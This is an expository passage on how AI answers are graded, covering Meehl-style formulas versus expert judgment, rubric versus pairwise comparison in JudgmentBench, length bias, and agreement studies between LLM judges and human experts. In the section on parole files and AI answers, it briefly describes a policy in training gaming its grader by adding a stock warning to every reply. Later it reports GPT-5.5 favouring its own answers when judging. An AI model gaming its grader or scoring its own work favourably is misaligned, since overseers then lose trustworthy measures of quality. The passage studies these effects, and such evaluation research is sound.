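One reason for the formulas' success is that people are inconsistent. An interviewer may give most weight to past achievements for one candidate and to the interview for the next. If these shifts are random, the interviewer's rating is the sum of a stable part, which reflects a usual way of weighing the evidence, and an error that has nothing to do with the outcome. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variance in the ratings. The error adds spread without adding information, so it lowers the correlation with the outcome:

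observed validity = validity of the stable part × √reliability

Suppose an interviewer's ratings have a validity of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.64. The square root of 0.64 is 0.80, so the stable part of the ratings has a validity of 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 0.625. A formula that reproduced the interviewer's usual weighting would therefore predict better than the interviewer, even though it would draw only on what the interviewer already knew.

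Researchers have built such formulas by fitting an equation to an expert's past ratings to estimate how much weight the expert usually gives each piece of information. They then use the equation in the expert's place. Kuncel and colleagues report that these models consistently outperform the experts they imitate. Experts' departures from their usual weights have turned out to contain little or no predictive information, so the models lose little or nothing by leaving them out.

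Averaging repeated judgments gives part of the same benefit. Four independent ratings by the same interviewer would have a combined reliability of about 0.88 and a validity of about 0.585, which is two-thirds of the way from 0.50 to 0.625. A developer can likewise run an LLM judge several times and average its scores.

The gain is much smaller when a judge already scores consistently. The small Qwen model that Norman and colleagues tested had a reliability above 0.95. If its validity were 0.50, removing the remaining random error would raise that only to about 0.51. But a judge that gives the same answer the same score on every run may still weigh different answers differently. For example, it might penalize a missing warning in a clumsy reply but not in a fluent one. A formula applies the same weights to every answer's marks, though the judge's preference for fluent prose can still affect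 the marks themselves.

A formula's weights matter less than one might expect. Dawes and colleagues explain that two weighted sums usually rank people in much the same order if every weight has the right sign and the pieces of information tend to rise and fall together. For example, if two test scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, a sum that counts the first score double has a correlation of 0.98 with a plain sum. If one sum doubles the first score and another doubles the second, the two sums still have a correlation of 0.93.

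This is why Burgess could do well with ones and zeros. It also helps people who write rubrics, since they often have no data from which to estimate weights. In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) recommend equal weights as the simplest method for employers in that position. But they caution that equal weights can predict worse than the best piece of information alone if the others are weak but closely related to it. Grove and Meehl likewise found that weighted formulas did better than unweighted sums.

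Weights matter much more when criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity do in a written answer. If the two scores in the example had a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the sums with opposite emphases would have a correlation of only 0.50 and would often rank two answers in opposite orders. Rubric writers whose criteria conflict can therefore take little reassurance from the research on equal weights.

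In the few settings where researchers have let experts adjust a formula's answer, the results were worse than the formula's alone. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick baseball's most valuable player from past seasons and told them, correctly, that a simple rule about team standings was right 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have scored higher by following it every time. Meijer and colleagues describe a safer way to use an expert's overall impression, which is to turn it into a rating and add it to the formula as one more item.

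### Recht's argument from averages

Recht thinks the formulas succeeded almost entirely because of how Meehl set up the contest. His four-step argument uses standard decision theory.

1. A forecaster sees only a person's recorded data, x, and gives a prediction, p. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, rates each prediction, and the forecaster's result is the average over everyone.

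2. People with identical records must get identical predictions, since nothing in the data distinguishes them. The average can therefore be split into one part for each possible record.

3. If q is the share of people with a given record for whom the event happens, that group's average score is q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0). The best prediction for the group depends only on q and the scoring function.

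4. Nobody knows q in advance, but if the future resembles the past, the rate among earlier people with the same record is a good estimate. The best method is therefore to look up, or calculate, a past rate, which is a statistical rule.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Lower is better, and the best prediction for any group is q. Suppose that ten parolees have identical records and three of them go on to offend. A table that predicts 0.3 for each man has an average score of 0.21. A psychiatrist who gives half of them 0.1 and the other half 0.5, without being able to tell who will offend, has an expected score of 0.25. The psychiatrist's average forecast is also 0.3, but treating identical records differently makes the score worse.

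Changing how decisions are scored does not give experts an advantage over formulas. Suppose a grader loses 99 points for releasing a dangerous AI answer and 1 point for holding back a safe one. The best policy is to hold back any answer if more than 1 percent of answers with the same record are dangerous. This is far more cautious than going with the more likely outcome, but it is still a rule about rates. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of metric determines the best decision.

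Recht's proof shows that the best possible rule is statistical, but the formulas people actually have may be poor ones, and a poor formula can lose to a good expert. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow more than two million possible records, far too many to learn a separate rate for each from 3,000 parolees. Burgess had to assume that men with the same total were alike, which Recht's proof doesn't guarantee. Recht also warns that formulas can suffer from missing data and from too few or too many factors, and that they grow less accurate as the population changes.

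It also can't explain all the findings, because it assumes that experts and formulas have the same data, and experts often lost even when they had more. That result depends on the random inconsistency described above and on experts giving weight to information that didn't help.

The argument is still useful for AI grading because it shows where to look for a rubric's weaknesses. The bicarbonate rubric has seven criteria, so if each is either met or not, it sorts every possible answer into one of 128 patterns. Answers with the same pattern get the same score, so changing the weights cannot separate two answers that differ only in something no criterion mentions. Separating them requires a new criterion or a judge who reads the answer itself.

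### Broken legs and trustworthy intuition

Meehl gave an example of the same problem. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays. This Friday the professor has a broken leg. The table is right about Fridays in general, but it doesn't account for the leg, so it still predicts 90 percent. Anyone who has seen the leg will predict something close to zero.

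Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but replied that they also think they have noticed a broken leg when they haven't, so someone should count how often they are right when they call a case exceptional. If their record in those cases is worse than the table's, they should follow the table. The baseball experiment shows the danger of skipping that check. The same check would suit an LLM judge that can overrule a rubric. A developer could have specialists review the answers on which it did so and count how many of its corrections were improvements.

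How often exceptions matter depends on the task. Parole records are short and similar, and events that decide a man's future, such as which old friends he meets in his first days out, often happen after the prediction, so neither a psychiatrist nor a formula could take them into account. But everything that makes an AI answer good or bad as a piece of text is already on the page, and one sentence out of a thousand can ruin it. Exceptions should therefore be both more common and easier to see in answers than in parole files. Meehl limited the claim for formulas to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones.

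In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described when an expert's intuition deserves trust. As Meijer and colleagues summarize it, skilled intuition is a form of recognition that people can develop only under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough that the available signs indicate what will happen, and people must be able to learn those signs, which usually requires prompt and clear feedback. Hiring meets neither condition, because future performance is hard to predict even with the best methods, and employers learn late, if ever, how their choices turned out. They seldom learn anything about the candidates they rejected.

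These conditions help reconcile Meehl's evidence with Galison's cases of trained readers who did better than rules. Stellar spectra and brain recordings have regular patterns, and students can practise on examples that experts have classified. Galison's readers were also recognizing what was in an image, whereas Meehl's experts were combining facts already recorded. Einhorn's pathologists did both, and were much better at recognizing than at combining. Dawes and colleagues admit that the line between the two is not always clear, since a reader who sees a "seizure" has already combined many details.

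By Kahneman and Klein's standard, an LLM judge has a good chance of developing sound judgment where answers can be checked, as in arithmetic or programming, because training can supply both the regularity and the feedback that the standard requires. It has a much weaker claim to sound judgment about medical advice if its training included no feedback from patients' outcomes. The same applies to human graders who never learn whether the answers they approved were right.

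### From parole files to AI answers

This research bears mainly on the last of the three steps of grading, combining the marks. It gives a good reason to have an LLM judge mark criteria separately and let a formula add up the marks, at least when the criteria are relevant and mostly agree. It provides much less evidence about whether the judge should use a list of criteria to read an answer. In these studies, people had usually chosen the information and turned it into numbers before the experts and formulas were compared, and Meijer and colleagues still leave experts to decide what information is worth using.

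A more basic difference is that researchers in these studies could check the predictions against outcomes. A parolee either violated parole or didn't, and a student earned grades, so researchers could tell which prediction was better without relying on the forecasters' opinions. Some AI output can be checked in a similar way, by seeing whether a forecast comes true or whether a program runs. But no later event shows how good an essay, a summary or most medical advice was. Researchers use human ratings instead, and these are often the kind of overall impression that did badly against formulas.

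Even real outcomes can mislead if earlier decisions determined which ones were observed. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, parole interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with whether men failed on parole, while a formula using three facts had a correlation of 0.22. Dawes and colleagues consider the objection that this test included only men whom the board had released, so it could not show whether the interviewers had been right to keep the others in prison. They reply that such excuses need evidence of their own. AI developers have the same problem when they learn how an answer worked out only if their grader approved it.

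The people in these studies also had little power to change their scores. Prisoners could behave well in the hope of parole, and Burgess wanted them to know that good conduct counted, but they could not change their age or past convictions. The psychology department at the University of Oregon published its admissions formula, which used test scores and college grades, but applicants who knew the formula still had to earn the grades.

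A policy in training writes everything its grader reads, so it can change all the evidence at once. It may learn to meet the easy criteria without getting better at the hard ones, for instance by adding a standard warning to every medical reply. Before training, a warning may be a useful sign, because careful answers tend to include both a warning and the right dose. Once every reply includes the warning, its presence no longer distinguishes careful answers from careless ones, and the correlation among criteria that made equal weights work for Burgess starts to weaken.

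## Experiments that grade the same work by rubric and by comparison

When no later outcome shows which grader was right, researchers can produce answers whose order of quality they set in advance and check which grading method recovers that order. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgmentBench* with practising lawyers, who graded some tasks by rubric and others by comparative judgment, choosing the better of two answers.

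### Thirty legal tasks and two ways of grading

The tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and represent the work of large American law firms. One is to write a version of an indemnification clause that favours the client, and another is to write questions to ask a client at a first interview. Each task has its own rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, which lawyers wrote and other lawyers reviewed. The rubrics award points for substance, structure and style, and deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

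Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. For each answer, the prompt set six qualities to the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate"). The qualities were depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. Setting the levels by prompt avoids defining quality by the lawyers' preferences, which would have made comparison win automatically, or by rubric totals, which would have done the same for rubrics.

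The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Nobody used both methods on the same task. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate (share of pairs in which the higher-level answer came out ahead) | 0.542 | 0.669 |
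| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median minutes per score or choice | 4.73 | 1.92 |

Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5 and an average rank correlation of 0. Comparison did better on both measures, and its lead in win rate was 0.127 (95 percent confidence interval 0.067 to 0.186). Eight LLM judges that graded the same material all had higher win rates when comparing answers than when using the rubric. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.4, at 0.599 by comparison and 0.427 by rubric, and largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 0.890 and 0.465. Another Claude model wrote the answers, so Claude judges may share its standard for "excellent".

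How much time comparison saves depends on the number of answers. Three answers need three scores or three pairwise choices, but ten answers need ten scores or 45 choices. At the median times, scoring ten answers takes about 47 minutes and comparing every pair takes about 86. Comparison can still be faster, because a ranking doesn't need every pair. The lawyers' times also don't include the time spent writing the rubrics.

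### How a win rate of 0.669 becomes a correlation of 0.908

Comparison has a modest lead by win rate, but by rank correlation it looks almost perfect and the rubrics look nearly useless. The results differ because the win rate counts each choice separately, while the rank correlation pools all the lawyers' choices on a task and then checks the resulting order.

With 30 tasks and three pairs of levels for each, the 1,530 choices come to an average of 17 per pair. Suppose that each choice independently has a 0.669 chance of favouring the higher level. The chance that at least 9 of the 17 do so is

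probability of a correct majority = sum, for k from 9 to 17, of C(17, k) × 0.669^k × 0.331^(17 − k) ≈ 0.93

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to pick k choices out of 17. A single lawyer picks the wrong answer about one time in three, but a majority of 17 is wrong only about one time in fourteen.

The calculation assumes that the chance is the same for every task, pair and lawyer, and that lawyers err independently. The data fit these assumptions fairly well. If they hold, two lawyers judging the same pair of levels should favour the same level 55.7 percent of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), and Yang and colleagues observed 55.3 percent. The pooled choices put two levels in the right order in 93, 83 or 97 percent of tasks, depending on the pair, averaging 91 percent.

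Yang and colleagues also averaged about 17 rubric scores for each level, but the averages put two levels in the right order in only 53 to 60 percent of tasks. Scores from more lawyers would make these averages more precise, but they would not correct the order if a rubric gives a "good" answer more points on average than an "excellent" one.

The rank correlation is also coarse, because with three levels and no ties, Spearman's correlation can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5. An average of about 0.908 would result if 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks were in perfect order and the rest had one such swap.

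Someone who can ask 17 experts about every pair should therefore look at the pooled result, while someone with one expert, or one LLM judge that makes the same errors on every run, should look at the win rate.

### Length

Pooling removes only the errors that graders make independently. If they share a bias, a larger panel follows it more reliably. A preference for longer answers is an obvious candidate in this experiment, because the "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones, and the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs.

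The lawyers weren't simply choosing the longer answer, since that would have given them a win rate of 0.993. Nor did they favour the higher level more often when the gap in length was larger. But length could still have influenced them, so Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to return for a second test. They left the "excellent" answers unchanged and had the model rewrite each lower-level answer to be longer than its rival by about as much as it had been shorter. In 300 such pairs, the share of choices favouring the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent, so the lawyers now preferred the lower-level answer more often than not.

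To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model in which L is the part that reverses when length does and Q is everything else:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two results gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66 percent of the original 20.3 points above chance. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95 percent interval for the share not due to length runs from about 6 to 57 percent.

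With length balanced, the model's estimated win rate is 0.57. Under the same assumptions as before, a majority of 17 such choices would be right about 72 percent of the time, instead of 93. That is still better than chance, but the near-perfect ranking depended heavily on length, which anyone can see without reading the answer.

The 66 percent does not measure bias, however, because a longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one misses, and telling a model to write more may have improved the lower-level answers. The statistical model also rests on the assumption that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. The lawyers repeated only the comparisons, so the effect of reversing length on the rubric scores is unknown.

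The LLM judges' results give another reason for caution. GPT-5.4-mini had a higher win rate in comparisons than the larger GPT-5.4, 0.702 against 0.599, but its choices were easier to predict from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. A statistical model using only those features scored 0.75 when predicting GPT-5.4-mini's choices, 0.57 for GPT-5.4's and 0.67 for the lawyers', where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The smaller judge may have recovered the intended order better because it relied more on surface features.

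### Were the rubrics suited to the task?

The rubrics plausibly did poorly because their criteria seldom distinguished one answer from another, a problem that has little to do with rubrics in general. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, in which both answers met the criterion, missed it, or earned the same partial credit. In comparisons of "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the "excellent" answer had the higher mark 14.1 percent of the time and the lower mark 10.5 percent of the time.

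Even a sound criterion can't separate two answers that both meet it. In a sample of five of the legal rubrics, 80 percent of the items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of these matched completeness, so the rubrics covered judgment and the handling of ambiguity much less.

Deductions made GPT-5.4 worse at ranking answers by rubric. On average, it gave "excellent" answers more positive points than "intermediate" ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more from them (3.0 against 1.9), so their net score was lower (7.3 against 7.5). Without deductions, its rubric scores for these two levels were in the right order in 83 percent of tasks instead of 37 percent. Removing deductions changed little for the lawyers.

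Longer answers have more room for mistakes, so some of the deductions may have been correct. If an "excellent" memo contained more invented facts than an "intermediate" one, it deserved to lose points under the rubric. The intended order reflects what the prompt asked for, which the model may not always have produced.

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Nagl also points out that the prompt raised or lowered every quality at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by generating answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. GPT-5.4 still did better when grading by comparison than by rubric, with win rates of 0.58 and 0.45, but no lawyers graded these mixed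 answers.

Better rubrics might narrow the gap. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) describes a method that drops criteria on which LLM judges often disagree. On JudgmentBench, it raised the agreement between LLM judges' marks and human marks from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The remaining marks are more dependable, but this does not show that they rank answers better, because the criteria that are hardest to mark may matter most. It is also hard to tell in advance which rubric is better. *PReMISE* (2026) compared several methods of producing rubrics, and the method whose rubrics produced the most agreement among LLM judges was not the one that best predicted people's preferences.

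### Essay marking before language models

Teachers and psychologists argued about whether to score or compare work long before anyone applied either method to AI. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people can compare two things more reliably than they can give either an absolute value. Alastair Pollitt, a researcher in educational assessment, applied the idea to school work in a 2012 paper. Markers repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a formula such as Bradley–Terry uses those choices to place the essays on a scale.

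Yang and colleagues, summarizing later research, report that comparison can be more reliable than rubric marking for complex work such as essays, and that it takes less mental effort. In 2020 Sims and colleagues tested both methods on writing by second-language learners and found that novice and experienced raters could reach similar reliability and validity when they compared essays.

Rubrics also have evidence in their favour. In a 2007 review, Jonsson and Svingby found that rubrics raise agreement between markers, especially when the criteria are separate, specific to the task, and accompanied by examples or training. Nagl describes an experiment with a German mock exam in public law, marked out of 18. The spread between markers was 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 in a group with one.

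A rubric produces high agreement partly by limiting what markers pay attention to, while comparison does so by giving them an easier question. Neither method protects against a shared preference for long essays. Overall impressions can still affect rubric scores, since a marker who likes an essay may mark it generously on every criterion (the halo effect).

Averaging also helps holistic marks. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, but the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Part of the apparent strength of comparison in JudgmentBench therefore comes from asking many people. An organization can do this with other methods too, provided that the method ranks better work higher on average.

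Supporters of comparison sometimes attribute its success to tacit expertise, an experienced reader's ability to recognize quality without being able to list its parts. JudgmentBench offers little support for this. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience had a win rate of 0.743 in comparisons, while those with 20 years or more had 0.557. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the gap may be partly due to chance. But if comparison worked by drawing on long experience, the senior lawyers should have done best. Thurstone's simpler explanation, that comparing is easier than scoring, fits better. The senior lawyers may also have judged quality by different standards from those in the prompt, in which case their low win rate would not indicate poor judgment.

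### What changes when the wording of a rubric changes

A poor rubric can make rubric grading itself look poor, so it matters which features of a rubric help. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and an open model, Llama 3.1, grade student essays and chatbots' attempts to follow instructions. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the order of the models' scores matched the order of human raters' scores.

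Examples and context helped GPT-4o on the essays. Adding context and three sample essays to the prompt, and asking about each criterion separately, raised tau for word choice in one set of essays from 0.439 to 0.554. On the instruction-following task, asking separate questions helped most. GPT-4o answered yes too readily when given the whole list of yes-or-no questions at once, and tau was only 0.167. Asking the same questions one at a time raised tau to 0.464.

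Even so, an overall score did better on that task, with a tau of 0.536 against human raters who also gave an overall score. On the essays, neither kind of rubric was consistently better. Separate criteria tended to help when the original instructions for an overall score were complicated, and to hurt when they were simple.

*ResearchRubrics*, a 2025 benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, also found that concrete examples helped, but that having a language model elaborate the criteria lowered agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite only the clauses on which LLM judges disagreed. On news summaries, this made the judges agree more with one another but no more with human experts. A clearer clause can lead every judge to the same interpretation, even if people meant something else.

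Finer scales aren't always an improvement either. Nagl reports that graders agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on criteria with partial credit, but warns that some of this agreement comes from coarse labels discarding information. For example, a yes-or-no criterion for explaining the bicarbonate dose gives the same score to one vague sentence and a full account of the risks.

The most direct challenge to the research on formulas is *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. It tested five ways of having an LLM judge apply a rubric to essays, biology answers, attempts to order DNA and replies to harmful requests. Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score came closest to the experts' scores overall. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria and adding up their scores with fitted weights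 did consistently worse than simpler methods, which is the opposite of what Meehl's evidence would suggest.

Several things could explain why the two results differ. Meehl's formulas predicted outcomes, while RAND's judges had to match experts' scores. If the experts weighed the evidence inconsistently or in complicated ways, a formula could measure quality better than the judges and still match the experts less well. RAND also ran its judges on settings that make their answers nearly repeatable, which left little random error for a formula to remove. The weights came from artificial answers that one language model wrote and another checked, with a person correcting obvious mistakes, so the weights may not have suited real answers. The judges were GPT-4.1 and other models of its generation or older, and newer models may handle separate criteria better.

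### Experiments that favour rubrics

JudgmentBench compared rubrics with choices between answers. Other experiments have an LLM judge score the same answers with and without a rubric, and rubrics do better in these experiments. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Its rubrics contain marking criteria and the official answer, so the experiment could remove one at a time.

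Removing the criteria made almost no difference. On 12 questions, differences between answers, rather than between judges, accounted for a 0.880 share of the variation in scores with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Removing the official answer as well lowered that share to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7.4 percent of full marks. Without an answer key, a judge has to work out the solution itself, and it apparently gives more credit when it is unsure.

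Lin also found no sign that the judges rewarded length when they had the rubric. An answer key may protect against that bias by giving the judge something other than the answer's appearance to go by. Because the experiment had no human graders, it can show that the judges agreed and recognized the official answer, but not that they gave partly correct answers the marks an examiner would.

Al Zubaer and colleagues (2026) did use human grades in *GradeLegal*, a German study that tested 27 models on 87 student answers to law exams. Nagl reports GPT-5's agreement with those grades, using a version of kappa that counts near misses as smaller disagreements. Compared with no help, giving GPT-5 both a sample solution and a grading scheme raised agreement from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The public law figure is based on only 16 answers, and the same material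 lowered agreement for a later model, GPT-5.1.

In the German study, the grading scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, while in Lin's experiment the official answer accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The two studies measured different things. An official answer may be enough for several judges to agree on how correct a reply is. Matching a particular examiner also requires knowing how many points that examiner gives for each step, which a sample solution doesn't show. A long legal opinion leaves examiners much more room to decide how to award points than a translation or a short calculation does.

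### Comparing answers with the rubric in hand

A judge can use a rubric when comparing two answers. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on final exams from American law schools. According to Nagl, GPT-5's grades for 205 student answers correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professors' rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. GPT-5 did no better when it compared pairs of answers using the rubric than when it scored them one at a time.

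The large advantage of comparison in JudgmentBench therefore disappeared here. The answers came from real students, who differ in what they know as well as in how well they write, and the rubrics came from the people whose grades the judge had to match. This standard favours rubrics, much as JudgmentBench may have favoured comparison by using prompts to set quality levels that also differed in length. Eric Posner, a co-author of the study, says that there is no single objective grade for an exam, and probably a range of reasonable ones. An article from the University of Chicago Law School, *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, reports his view that a more structured rubric brings the machine closer to a particular professor's approach but limits its judgment when a student offers something creative or unexpected.

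Yang and colleagues don't conclude from their results that developers should abandon rubrics. Comparing memos produces a ranking but doesn't show why one memo beat another. A rubric can show that a model keeps missing exceptions to a rule, so its developer knows what to fix. Like the rules Porter describes, a rubric also lets an outsider dispute a single mark.

Comparative grading also has no fixed standard, so a student's rank depends on who else took the exam. Nagl notes that German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which a bare preference can't supply.

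Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons, or deriving rubrics from comparisons afterwards. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) already derives rubrics from comparisons during training. A judge could also compare each new answer with a few stored answers whose grades experts have settled, and be required to give a reason for every criterion. The stored answers would provide a fixed standard, and candidates could contest the reasons. The judge would still have the easier task of comparing. Nagl lists this combination among the methods that nobody has yet tested on legal answers.

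## Studies of agreement between AI graders and experts

An agreement study is usually the best available test of an LLM judge when the answers have neither a later outcome to check the grades against nor an intended order of quality. The judge and human experts grade the same answers separately, and researchers measure how closely their marks match. Chehbouni and colleagues classify this as a test of convergent validity, meaning how closely a measure follows another that people already accept.

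Some studies leave out the experts and report how well several LLM judges agree with one another. That is much cheaper, but it is weaker evidence, because the judges may share the same mistakes. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

score = quality + shared bias + individual error

If each judge's score is the sum of three independent parts, quality, a bias all the judges share, and the judge's own error, with variances of 1, 2 and 1, then two judges' scores have a correlation of (1 + 2) ÷ 4, or 0.75. But each judge's correlation with quality is only √(1 ÷ 4), or 0.50. Averaging more judges reduces the individual errors but not the shared bias, so the average score's correlation with quality can't exceed √(1 ÷ 3), or about 0.58.

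Now suppose the judges share no bias, and each has an individual error with a variance of 3. The correlation between two judges falls to 0.25, but the average of 20 such judges has a correlation of 0.93 with quality, so this panel is much better than the one whose judges agree more.

### From general chat to harder questions

The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in general chat more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure did much to win acceptance for LLM judges, but it was a raw percentage, not corrected for chance. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that each one's agreement on MT-Bench fell by 34 to 41 percentage points after that correction. A drop of that size would turn 80 percent into a kappa of about 0.39 to 0.46. Some judges also moved by as many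 as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a good result on chat doesn't reliably predict how a judge will perform on other tasks.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well LLM judges agree with one another and how well they agree with people. Five LLM judges and three people scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. One of the three criteria, task quality, covered requirements that a reader can check. The researchers treated the other two, acceptable language and hallucinations (invented facts), as subjective. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair.

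| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the subjective criteria, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as the people agreed with one another, but they agreed with the people much less. A developer who saw only the agreement among the AI judges would have missed this.

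A share of 100 percent would mean that a judge predicts one person's mark as well as another person does. This is short of perfect, because people's marks contain errors. For task quality, two raters correlate at 0.474. A judge that matched the raters' shared view exactly would correlate at √0.474, or 0.69, with a single rater, which is 145 percent of the level between two people.

AI judges can seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other if the judges are compared with the average of several raters. The average is easier to match because some of the raters' errors cancel out. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared each judge with the average of their three raters, the judges' correlation for task quality would have risen from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. Nagl finds the same uneven comparison in a study of legal research. Its judges had a kappa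 of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority vote of three attorneys, while single attorneys had a kappa of 0.64 with each other.

To see whether a panel would help, Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one human rater at a time and compared both that rater and the judges with the average of the other two raters. For task quality, the average of two judges agreed with the other raters more closely than the set-aside rater did. For acceptable language, the published angles convert to correlations of about 0.38 for all five judges, a projected 0.40 for an unlimited panel of similar judges, and 0.43 for one rater. For hallucinations, the gap is smaller, with about 0.43 for the unlimited panel and 0.44 for one rater.

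The contrast between checkable and subjective criteria rests on only one checkable criterion. The gap between how closely the judges agreed with each other and how closely they agreed with people varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The correlations can't show whether the judges failed to detect something that people noticed, or detected it and gave it less weight.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on Chinese law, found a similar pattern in rankings of models. Its main LLM judge marked legal answers against rubrics written by lawyers. Three other LLM judges ranked 18 models almost exactly as the main judge did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.97 to 0.99, while the main judge's tau with three legal experts averaged 0.80. Agreement was easier for the judges, because the 18 models included several that any grader would put near the bottom, while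 the experts ranked only six fairly strong ones. On single criteria, the main judge's kappa with the experts was 0.59, so a judge can rank models much as experts do while disagreeing with them on many individual marks.

### Doctors and LLM judges

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, collected 620 questions that American doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without knowing which system had written each answer, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

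Everyone rated each pair on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, which produced five rankings of the four systems. Each ranking contains six pairs of systems, so the five rankings contain 30. If there were no ties, the average tau shows how many of those 30 pairs a judge put in the same order as the doctors.

| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the doctors' order |
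|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| The judges as a panel | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Guessing would order about 15 pairs correctly. The panel did worse than two of its three members, so combining judges did not help here.

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the doctors ranked them last on all five qualities. With four systems, moving one from last place to first lowers tau from 1 to 0, even if the other three stay in the correct order. Self-preference alone could therefore account for much of GPT-5.5's poor result.

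Some of the other errors may not be errors. On accuracy, Claude's win rate was 1.5 percentage points below its loss rate, and Gemini's was 2.1 points below. That 0.6-point gap is far too small to show which of the two the doctors preferred, but a judge that swapped them would still lose 0.33 of its tau for accuracy. The LLM judges mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so they would have been more useful to a buyer choosing one product than to a regulator looking for the weakest.

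The doctors judged the best system to be OpenEvidence, which also ran the survey and paid them. The researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2 percent of the doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. Its existing users rated it more highly than other doctors did, though both groups put it first. The LLM judges were set to use minimal reasoning and might have done better with more.

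### Lawyers and LLM judges

German law exams are a hard test for any grader because even experienced markers differ widely. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who had written them. People wrote 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. On average, the highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale.

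GPT-5.4-mini, the main judge, differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points on a typical solution, but was neither stricter nor more lenient overall. Its marks fell within the range of human disagreement, but that range is so wide that marks can fall within it without being very accurate.

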